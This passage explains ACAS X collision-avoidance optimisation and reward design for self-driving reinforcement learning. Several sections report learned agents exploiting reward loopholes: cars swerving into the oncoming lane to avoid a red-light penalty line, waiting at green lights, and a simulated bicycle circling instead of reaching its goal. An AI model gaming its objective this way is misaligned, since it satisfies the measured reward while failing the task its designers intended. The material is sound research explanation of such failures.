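In *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) describe one version of this MDP, whose state has five variables. The "intruder" is the other aircraft.

| Variable | Range | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −4,000 to 4,000 ft | 31 |
| Own vertical rate | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min | 25 |
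| Intruder's vertical rate | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Time until a possible near-collision | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | | 19 |

Value iteration needs a finite list of states, but altitude and vertical rate are continuous, so the designers discretized them, keeping only certain values of each. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 15 million states. The grid is coarse, with neighboring altitudes 267 feet apart on average. For a situation between grid points, ACAS X interpolates by taking a weighted average of the costs stored for the surrounding points. Because advisories such as "climb" and "descend" can't be averaged, the table holds a cost for every advisory in every state rather than only the best advisory.

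The system chooses among eleven actions. One is "clear of conflict", which means no advisory. The others are advisories not to climb, not to descend, to maintain the present climb or descent, or to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. Earlier advisories limit which ones can follow. An advisory to climb at 2,500 feet per minute, for example, can only follow a weaker climb advisory. The state therefore has to include the current advisory to have the Markov property.

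In the transition model, random accelerations change the vertical rates of both aircraft. The pilot takes five seconds on average to respond to a first advisory, but responds to later ones in three seconds on average and maneuvers more sharply. The time until the possible near-collision falls by one second every second.

Asmar and Kochenderfer use costs instead of rewards, so the optimal policy has the lowest expected total. These are some of the entries in their table:

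| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near-collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.0025 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.008 |
| Weakening an advisory | 0.001 |
| Advising a maneuver when the altitudes differ by over 1,000 ft | 0.03 |
| "Maintain" advisory at less than 1,500 ft/min | 1 |
| Each step with no advisory | −0.000000001 |

A near-collision here means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The tiny negative cost in the last row is a reward for ending an advisory once the danger has passed.

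### Working backward from the near-collision

The solution method, dynamic programming, is value iteration with a fixed end. The Bellman equation has no discount factor, and it takes a minimum instead of a maximum because the values are costs. The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft pass and works backward one second at a time. Each sweep computes the final costs for one more second, whereas the battery robot's values only approached their limits.

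Suppose our aircraft is flying level. An intruder 500 feet below is climbing at 1,200 feet per minute and will pass in 25 seconds, at exactly our altitude if it keeps climbing. Most pilots in this position are about to level off, so we assume a 90% chance that the intruder levels off within five seconds, 400 feet below us, and a 10% chance that it keeps climbing. If our pilot takes five seconds to respond, an advisory issued now to climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains 461 feet by the time the aircraft pass. The same advisory issued five seconds later gains 336 feet. We also assume that the early advisory always works and the later one fails once in a thousand times. These probabilities are invented, but the costs come from the table, leaving out its penalty for changes in vertical rate.

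| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| Advise now | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Wait five seconds, then advise if the intruder is still climbing | 0.1 × (0.0025 + 0.001) | 0.00035 |

Waiting is best because it usually avoids the penalty for an alert. It would remain best unless the later advisory failed more than 2.25% of the time. Even if every late advisory had to be strengthened, the penalty for waiting would be 0.00125, half the penalty for advising now. Dynamic programming makes this comparison second by second in all 15 million states. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that, with the resulting policy, ACAS X waits about five seconds longer than TCAS to alert when two level aircraft approach head-on.

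### Averaging over what the sensors leave open

The sensors measure altitude and direction imperfectly, so in flight the problem is a POMDP. ACAS X represents its belief state as a set of weighted samples. Each sample is one possible state, and its weight is the probability of that state. Every second the system looks up the cost of each advisory for each sample, averages the costs by weight and picks the advisory with the lowest average:

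$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the weight of state $s$, and $J(s,a)$ is the cost stored for advisory $a$ in that state.

In the example, suppose there are 20 seconds left and the tracker cannot tell whether the intruder has leveled off. Suppose also that delaying the advisory by another second would raise its chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.6%. With one sample for each possibility, the costs are:

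| | Intruder still climbing | Intruder level |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a climb | 0.0035 | 0.0025 |
| No advisory yet | 0.0085 | 0 |

Advising a climb has the lower average when the weight on "still climbing" is above one third. At a weight of 0.4, the averages are 0.0029 for advising and 0.0034 for waiting, so ACAS X would advise a climb. TCAS uses a single estimate of the most likely state, which here would be a level intruder that needs no advisory.

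The averaging is an approximation that treats the true state as if it will be known from the next second onward, as in the example of the battery robot whose mechanic was about to repair the gauge. An exact solution would also account for how much the system can expect to learn by waiting, but it would be far too large to compute.

The time until the aircraft pass depends on their horizontal motion, but adding their turns and speeds to the grid would make it too big. The designers instead solve the vertical problem as if the time were known and then average over the possible times. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe an early version in which a separate table gives the probability of each time for every horizontal position. Computing that table took 100 seconds on one processor core.

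Their paper also follows one simulated encounter, using different costs from those in the table above. After 19 seconds, the expected cost was 0.044 for descending, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for climbing, so the system advised a descent. It strengthened the advisory two seconds later, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. TCAS gave its first advisory 25 seconds into the encounter and did not prevent a near-collision. Throughout the encounter, the new system also used the aircraft's vertical rate to update, by Bayes' rule, its probability that the pilot was complying.

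### Nine rounds of tuning

The cost of 0.0025 for an alert came from tuning, not from a study of how much alerts bother pilots. Asmar and Kochenderfer write that the costs were "chosen after several iterations of tuning the logic." *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes that process, which took nine rounds in fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a table, ran it on simulated encounters and changed the costs wherever the behavior was unsatisfactory. The tests covered safety, disruption to normal traffic and acceptability to pilots. The team required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

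The first table was safer than TCAS overall, but pilots would hardly have trusted it. It reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS and issued 54% more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter. Early tables also issued too many advisories to climb or descend, so the team added a penalty that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one. This replaced many of those advisories with milder ones, such as leveling off.

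The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues estimated it on millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. The risk ratio was 1.48% for ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS. So for every 1,000 near-collisions without a system, there would be about 15 with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. ACAS X itself causes more than half of those 15, by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

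The figures for alerts are less consistent. Holland and colleagues report a 59% reduction compared with TCAS in their abstract and summary table but 50% in their section on alert rates, and they do not explain the difference. They counted alerts on recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters from a program that monitors TCAS advisories. These recordings probably contain too few encounters where only ACAS X would alert, and the team had also used them to guide the tuning. Asmar and Kochenderfer avoided the first problem because they simulated encounters from a general model of the airspace. They found 47% fewer alerts when both aircraft carried ACAS X than when both carried TCAS.

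ACAS X does not improve on TCAS in every respect. It strengthens its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and issues a stronger one only if necessary.

The designers at Lincoln Laboratory adjusted the costs until the optimal policy passed their tests, so the tests show what they wanted better than the final costs do. Those costs weight one near-collision the same as 400 alerts, but nobody began with that judgment. The same table gives a weak "maintain" advisory a cost of 1, equal to that of a near-collision, which in effect bans the advisory, though surely no one at the laboratory considers the two equally bad. The existence theorem guarantees that the policy is optimal for those costs, but not that it will pass the tests. Researchers on self-driving cars often design rewards by similar trial and error.

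The tuned costs do not identify one set of preferences, because many different sets of costs could lead to policies that pass the same tests. An economist might therefore be wrong to infer the designers' preferences from the tuning, as one infers a shopper's from purchases.

### Costs added in flight

Some of the behavior the designers wanted depends on the past. For example, they wanted to discourage changing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it. To include this in the MDP, the state would need a counter from 0 to 10 for the seconds since the last change, which would multiply the 15 million states by eleven. ACAS X instead adds "online costs" during the flight, after looking up each advisory's cost in the table and before picking the advisory with the lowest total.

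This saves memory, but the policy no longer comes directly from the optimization. Reversing an advisory within ten seconds incurs an online cost of 0.05, on top of the 0.008 in the MDP. The stored costs include only the 0.008, so when ACAS X picks its first advisory, it underestimates the cost of reversing it later. The policy flown is optimal neither for the original costs, since the system has added others, nor for the combined costs, since the lookahead ignores the additions.

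Other online costs are infinite, so they rule out the advisories they apply to. ACAS X issues no advisory during the first three seconds of tracking an intruder, while its estimates settle. Near the ground, it stops issuing advisories to a descending aircraft at 900 feet and starts issuing them to a climbing aircraft at 1,100 feet.

The low-altitude rule mattered in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington and 67 people died. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS program, told investigators that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, would have advised a maneuver at that height. Both would have given only a traffic alert, which points out the other aircraft without telling the pilots what to do. Solving the MDP better would not have changed this, because the rule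 overrides the table.

### A wrong model of the pilot

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested what happens when real pilots differ from the pilot in the model. They computed one table for each of three kinds of pilot. The first always responds after exactly five seconds, or three for later advisories. The other two respond at random, with a 1 in 6 chance each second (also five seconds on average), or 1 in 4 for later advisories. When the advisory changes, one of these two drops the old maneuver at once, while the other may continue it for a while. The researchers then ran every table, and TCAS, with every kind of pilot on half a million simulated encounters. The results below are near-collisions per 100,000 encounters.

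| Pilot in the simulation | Table for exact delays | Table for random delays, old maneuver dropped | Table for random delays, old maneuver may continue | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact delays | 5.78 | 5.86 | 7.28 | 11.3 |
| Random delays, old maneuver dropped | 14.0 | 7.19 | 7.86 | 26.9 |
| Random delays, old maneuver may continue | 9.31 | 6.45 | 6.73 | 20.6 |

The table for exact delays has the lowest rate in its row with the pilot it was made for, but its rate rises by 142% and 61% with the other two pilots. A designer who tested it only with the pilot assumed in its design would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

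The two tables for random delays are much more robust, but they issue alerts in about 13% of encounters instead of 11.5%. Small differences in near-collisions mean little, because the standard errors average 10% of the estimates. All three tables outperform TCAS with every pilot, even when their model of the pilot is wrong.

A probabilistic model can be wrong too. Asmar and Kochenderfer's table already allowed for random pilot delays averaging five and three seconds. When they made one of the two pilots in an encounter respond two seconds later than usual, the risk ratio of ACAS X rose by around 130%, from 0.33% to between 0.7% and 0.8%. The risk ratio of TCAS started higher and rose by only about 35%, to between 1.1% and 1.3%. ACAS X was still safer, but its safety depended more on a prompt response.

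### When the other aircraft also has a system

The MDP treats the intruder as an aircraft without a collision avoidance system, moving according to fixed probabilities. If the intruder also has a system, both systems may advise a climb and increase the risk of collision. There is a model in which each aircraft decides from its own imperfect observations, but in general it takes too long to solve.

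ACAS X instead uses the TCAS coordination scheme. When one system selects a climb, it sends the other aircraft a message not to climb, and usually the first choice stands. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address has priority and the other has to reverse, which is the kind of traffic rule that the two robots at the narrow door lacked.

Asmar and Kochenderfer enforced this scheme through infinite online costs and then added refinements. They tested each stage on half a million simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft.

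| Coordination | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination | 4.92% |
| ACAS X with priority by address | 1.07% |
| The same, but the priority aircraft's first advisory must fit one the other has already issued | 0.59% |
| ACAS X with all online costs | 0.33% |
| TCAS | 0.88% |

Without any coordination, the supposedly optimal table did more than five times worse than TCAS. The online costs therefore account for much of the safety in these encounters, even though they make the system suboptimal in theory.

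One refinement forbids the priority aircraft from reversing for ten seconds after a conflicting message if the two aircraft are within 200 feet vertically. This gives the tracker time to detect a maneuver that the intruder may already have begun. The rule relies on the other pilot's cooperation. When that pilot ignored every advisory, the rule raised the risk ratio from 2.5% to 2.9%.

Pilots have ignored advisories. In 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 initially followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of their TCAS advisory, and missed another airliner by a few meters. According to FlightGlobal, a similar conflict between a controller's instruction and a TCAS advisory led to the collision over Überlingen, Germany, the following year.

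Adding a second intruder's altitude, vertical rate and time to the grid would raise the number of states from 15 million to nearly 500 billion, so ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately and combines them. The method of combining them can change which action is chosen. Suppose climbing has a cost of 11 for one intruder and 0 for the other, while descending has costs of 7 and 8. Adding the costs gives 11 for climbing and 15 for descending, which favors climbing. Taking only the larger cost for each action gives 11 and 8, which favors descending. Adding counts the cost of a single alert twice, which can delay the alert, but taking the larger cost doesn't account for two moderate risks being worse than one. In the simulations the two methods did about equally well. With two unequipped intruders, the risk ratio was 10.4% for the larger cost and 10.3% for the sum, compared with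 13.0% for TCAS.

### Revising costs instead of rules

The designers of ACAS X argue that explicit models and costs are easier to revise than rules. They never claimed that their costs were the true ones. Holland and colleagues point out that the latest version of TCAS, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it changed little. Its rules depend on one another and on a particular kind of sensor. In ACAS X, an engineer can change a cost or the model of the pilot and let the computer work out a new policy. Nine revised tables in fifteen months are good evidence that this works.

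The comparison slightly favors the newer system, because the six years include validation and the fifteen months ended before the first planned flight test. The online costs also resemble the old rulebook in many ways, with altitude thresholds, ten-second timers and special cases for particular encounters. Engineers added several of these after simulated encounters went wrong. But most of the decision still comes from the table, so a new sensor or a slower pilot doesn't require rewriting everything.

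Explicit costs also don't make the resulting policy easy to understand, since nobody can read a table of 15 million states. The engineers plot the advisory at each altitude and time, and Holland's team examined hundreds of individual encounters. This is how they found the ten reversals in 21 seconds, which no one could have predicted from the costs.

### Approval and use in 2025 and 2026

Regulators approved ACAS Xa much more slowly than engineers tuned it. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020. The FAA's Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, slides for a September 2023 workshop, that the agency had not certified any equipment under that standard or received an application. It had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS in March 2022.

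In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) has allowed airliners to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS 7.1 since March 10, 2025. It follows an amendment to the international standards, ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers ACAS Xa together with Xo, an added function for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. As of April 2025, Europe had approved no other member of the ACAS X family.

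The number of aircraft with the new system is harder to establish. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft as airlines renew their avionics. The regulators' documents confirm only that airlines are allowed to use it.

The Potomac collision has drawn attention to ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, which is still in development. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype on the helicopter gave its crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision. The US House's ALERT Act of 2026 includes provisions on both ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. The competing ROTOR Act would instead require equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA issued standards, effective February 26, 2026, that include a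 class of radar to support ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

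## Self-driving cars and what their reward functions prefer

The engineers of ACAS X could compute the best policy for every set of costs they tried, so if that policy behaved badly, they knew the fault was in the costs or the model. Researchers who train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning rarely have this certainty, because training may produce a policy that is far from optimal. Bad driving can come from poor training as easily as from a poor reward function, so it helps to examine the reward function by itself.

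Knox and colleagues reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all published by 2021. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run.

### A crash halfway against a parked car

A reward function prefers one run to another if it gives the first a higher return. Knox and colleagues compared two runs, and almost everyone would agree on which is better. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked.

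The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, since a collision seemed impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The table shows the undiscounted returns for five of them.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Camera-based driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
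| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection with blocked views, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the reward functions in the last two rows rank parking above crashing. Under the first row's function, the car earns 1 for each meter of progress, so it has 500 by the halfway point. It gains 3 for speeding up and loses 2 for leaving its lane. The penalty for the crash itself is 0.00002 if the damage is total, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimeters of progress.

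One of the seven functions that preferred the crash came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues warn against judging it by the standards of real roads. They also say they don't mean to condemn the papers, many of which they consider excellent in other respects.

### Indifference points

The two functions that passed can still be far too tolerant of crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues compared parking with a gamble in which the car arrives safely with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. If parking ranks between the two outcomes, some value of $p$ makes the gamble exactly as good as parking, which utility theory guarantees through its continuity axiom. This $p$ is the indifference point. Writing $G$ for the return, it satisfies

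$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Rearranging gives the number of safe trips per crash at which driving and parking are equally good:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}.$$

The numerator is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it gains by arriving instead of staying parked. Suppose a crash has a return of −10, parking −5 and a safe arrival 10. The loss is 5 and the gain is 15, so driving and parking have the same expected return when the car completes one safe trip for every three crashes, which means the probability of a safe arrival is $p = 0.25$. On a 1 km route, the car covers a third of a kilometer on safe trips for each crash, plus half a kilometer on the trip that ends in the crash. Under this reward function, driving is therefore as good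 as parking even if the car crashes every 0.83 km.

The intersection function in the table accepts a crash every 0.11 km. The crowd function is the strictest of the nine and accepts one every 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 for its crash return, which leaves out the effect of speed. Its indifference point matches the −2,342 in the table.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine functions required safer driving than this. The strictest allowed about 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate, which implies that the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per crash. In the 1 km example, the return for a crash would have to be about −30,000 instead of −10 to require driving as safe as theirs.

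These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but a 2,000-fold gap allows for large errors in both. A more serious limitation is that an indifference point doesn't predict how a trained car will drive. All nine functions give the highest return to a safe arrival, so crashing would only lower the return of a car that can always arrive safely. The ranking of crashing and parking matters when safe arrival is uncertain, as in heavy snow or with a half-trained policy. Discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, can also weaken a crash penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the penalty for a crash half a minute away shrinks to 5% of its full value.

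### Shaping, and a bicycle that rode in circles

A drive can last many minutes, and a learner rewarded only on arrival may never arrive and so never learn what earns the reward. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for behavior that should help the agent reach its goal. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed and arguable cases in two more. The shaping rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalized them for leaving the center of the lane or steering away from straight ahead. One reward function penalized the car for having its turn signal on.

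Such hints can conflict with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping separated it from the reward for the task itself, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two, the racing paper, reported that its cars missed the best racing line because the reward kept them in the center of the track.

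Shaping can also make it optimal never to reach the goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle in a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last. Each move along the row earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move along the row toward the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going back and forth earns 1 every two moves. Riding from the first position straight to the goal earns 106 in total, but without discounting or a time limit, a bicycle that goes back and forth forever will eventually earn more.

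Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. In a passage Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

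Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this danger. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a short proof that this does not change which policies are optimal. Over a run of $T$ steps, the added rewards sum to

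$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the run never ends, and if the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

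For the bicycle, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and 9 at the goal. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2 every two moves, as it did before shaping. Individual steps in a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but looping cannot raise any policy's total reward.

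Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that shaping without this form makes a worse policy look optimal in at least one decision problem. Other shaping may still work for a designer who knows more about the problem, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

If runs can end, the proof also requires all endings to have the same potential. The progress reward in the CARLA paper does not meet this condition. It is a change in potential, where the potential is the distance covered along the route, so driving in circles earns nothing. But a car that crashes halfway ends the run with a potential of 500, while a parked car ends with 0. Giving every ending a potential of 0 would subtract 500 points at the crash and 1,000 on arrival. The returns would then be only 1 for crashing, 0 for parking and 3 for arriving, because the paper had no separate reward for reaching the destination.

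The best potential is the optimal value of each state, which a designer doesn't know but can try to estimate. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates are set to the potentials. Such shaping therefore works like a better first guess, which experience can correct.

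### Outcomes that the reward leaves out

Even without shaping, the designer has to decide which outcomes count. Outcomes left out of the reward function don't affect the reward, so a car rewarded for progress but not comfort may learn to accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers sick. Counting an outcome twice can also distort the reward. If collisions and repair costs carry separate penalties, a dented car incurs both, and the total can overstate the importance of the dent compared with an injury.

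Even progress is hard to define. Knox and colleagues show the weakness of the natural measure, the fraction of the route completed, by comparing two taxi services. One always drops its passengers off halfway, while the other cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. Both complete half of the route on average, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the second.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests measuring every outcome in money, so that a designer can add outcomes up without inventing weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at \$11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a trip is worth \$10 more to everyone involved than staying at home, and the only risk is a crash that kills one person. By the indifference formula, the trip is worth making only if there are at least 1.16 million safe trips per death. This standard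 is far stricter than the one implied by any of the nine reward functions, and it rests on an explicit valuation that others can dispute. Breaking the law is harder to price because the penalties include fines, lost time and prison, and because it imposes costs on others.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with its behavior.

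Unlike the designers of ACAS X, a team that tunes a reward with an imperfect learner may end up compensating for the learner's faults. The reward then suits one algorithm and one length of training, and may produce different behavior if either changes. It also gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons with others.

Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that trial-and-error tuning had removed any. They also accept tuning when a designer adjusts shaping rewards that are kept separate from the task reward, or revises the task reward after learning something new about what people want. The ACAS X team did the latter when it raised the penalty for reversals.

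### Would a heavy crash penalty keep the car parked?

One objection to strict penalties is that a beginner may learn never to drive. In the 1 km example, meeting the drunk teenagers' standard requires a return of −30,000 for a crash. A beginner that crashes on half of its trips then averages about −15,000 by driving and −5 by staying parked. Driving becomes worthwhile only when the car crashes no more than about once in 2,000 trips, and it can't practice while parked. With the original crash return of −10, the same beginner averages 0 by driving, which is still better than staying parked.

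Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or use rigorous shaping. For example, training could begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They argue that the true reward describes the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They left testing these suggestions to future work. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a related algorithm that gradually removes the shaping rewards, restoring the original optimal policies by the end of training.

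*DriveMind* (2025) reports that an earlier system whose only reward was a penalty for collisions often learned to stay still, and that another learning algorithm also ended up at nearly zero speed. Those rewards offered nothing for driving, so staying still was the optimal policy. The objection, however, concerns cars that would earn more reward by driving but never learn this.

Another remedy is to penalize idling. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, sets a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for collisions. This gets cars moving, but it also lets riskier driving score better than parking. If the return for parking in the 1 km example falls from −5 to −8, driving scores at least as well as parking with up to nine crashes per safe trip instead of three.

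### One reward for completing the route

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct response to the criticism of shaped rewards, and it cites the review by Knox and colleagues. The paper examines Roach, an earlier system that adds up rewards for speed, position and direction. Roach sets the desired speed at a red light to zero, so a car standing there earns the full speed reward. Some cars learned to keep waiting when the light turned green, because another red light would soon follow.

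CaRL replaces the sum with a single reward for route completion:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in the current step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 but drops below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule, such as a speed limit. A collision ends the run, and $T$ is a final penalty of 1 for colliding or running a red light. Since a route is worth only 100 points in total, waiting at a green light earns nothing.

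Simple rewards had a reputation for being too hard to learn from, and the first results with CaRL's reward supported this. With small batches of experience per update, cars trained on it had a driving score of 21, compared with 34 for cars trained on Roach's reward. The driving score, measured in simulation, is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. With batches four times as large, CaRL's cars scored 38 and Roach's only 2, because many of Roach's learned not to drive. After 300 million training steps, CaRL scored 64. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had information about the test scenarios that a real car would not have.

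CaRL's reward still fails the test because it ranks crashing above staying parked. A car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that policies early in training would not be punished for starting to drive. The car learns to avoid crashes mainly because a crash prevents it from earning the reward for the rest of the route. They argue correctly that the best policy under their reward is also the best under the benchmark's score, but this does not establish how the reward ranks policies that can't complete the route safely.

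### Millions of kilometers and a gap at the red light

Gigaflow, a system from 2025, trained cars in simulated traffic with copies of themselves, using no examples of human driving. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar system on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on real roads. Each simulated driver gets random reward weights, so some avoid collisions above all else and others give them little weight. A driver earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. It loses $C(1 + 0.1v)$ for hitting another vehicle, where $v$ is the driver's speed in meters per second and $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

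The indifference formula shows how strict these rewards are. At 10 meters per second, a route of eight waypoints spaced five seconds apart is 400 meters long and earns a reward of 2. For the strictest driver, with $C = 1$, a crash carries a penalty of 2. Without the small rewards for speed and lane position, crashing halfway returns −1, parking returns 0 and arriving returns 2. This driver accepts up to two crashes per safe trip, or one every 400 meters. Drivers with $C$ below 0.5 prefer crashing halfway to parking.

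Yet Gigaflow, whose reward has a similar form, reported more than 3 million simulated kilometers between collisions or departures from the road. This is strong evidence that a lenient reward can produce a careful driver if the car can learn to arrive safely. The two smaller models in Tartu did much worse. The one that was better at completing routes scored 29 on a set of CARLA test routes where Gigaflow scored 93, and Sisask and colleagues consider that model's collision rate too high for real roads.

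The weights affected behavior, but increasing them did not always change it. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a $C$ below 0.1. Raising the penalty for leaving the road above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. Similarly, the battery robot's policy changes only when the rescue penalty crosses a threshold.

Some failures came directly from the way the reward was written. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalizes cars for crossing it. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this loophole. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although its reward seems to be very similar, so not every learner exploits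 such a loophole.

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the reward contains no penalty for failing to stop. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% occurred when the car had no other vehicle to yield to, and 14% created a dangerous situation. When the researchers hid the stop lines in 63 test scenes, the cars' behavior changed in only one. An extra penalty for driving through an intersection on red could close the loophole at traffic lights, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded. They suggest combining self-play with data from human drivers.

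### Rewards written by people and by language models

Many reward functions are still hand-written sums. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, plus rewards for speed and progress. If parking earns 0, a policy with five vehicle collisions for every two safe trips scores the same as staying parked on the final rewards alone, and higher once speed and progress are included. Designers also still tune the values, as in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), which set its values of 2, 10 and 50 "after empirical fine-tuning".

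Other researchers have developed ways to inspect a reward. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to search for cases that break a stated rule, such as cases where other rewards make up for a loss of safety. Designers can run this check before training, and after training they can look at which parts of the scene a network gives weight to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared networks trained on three different rewards in 50 real driving scenes and found that the reward systematically changed these weights. However, the weights are not always a reliable guide to why a network acts as it does.

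Language models can now write reward functions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes reward functions from a written description of the desired behavior in a racing game. A model that can interpret images compares the resulting drivers, and people give feedback. The system produced drivers competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program. Peter Stone, who co-wrote the review with Knox, also co-wrote this paper.

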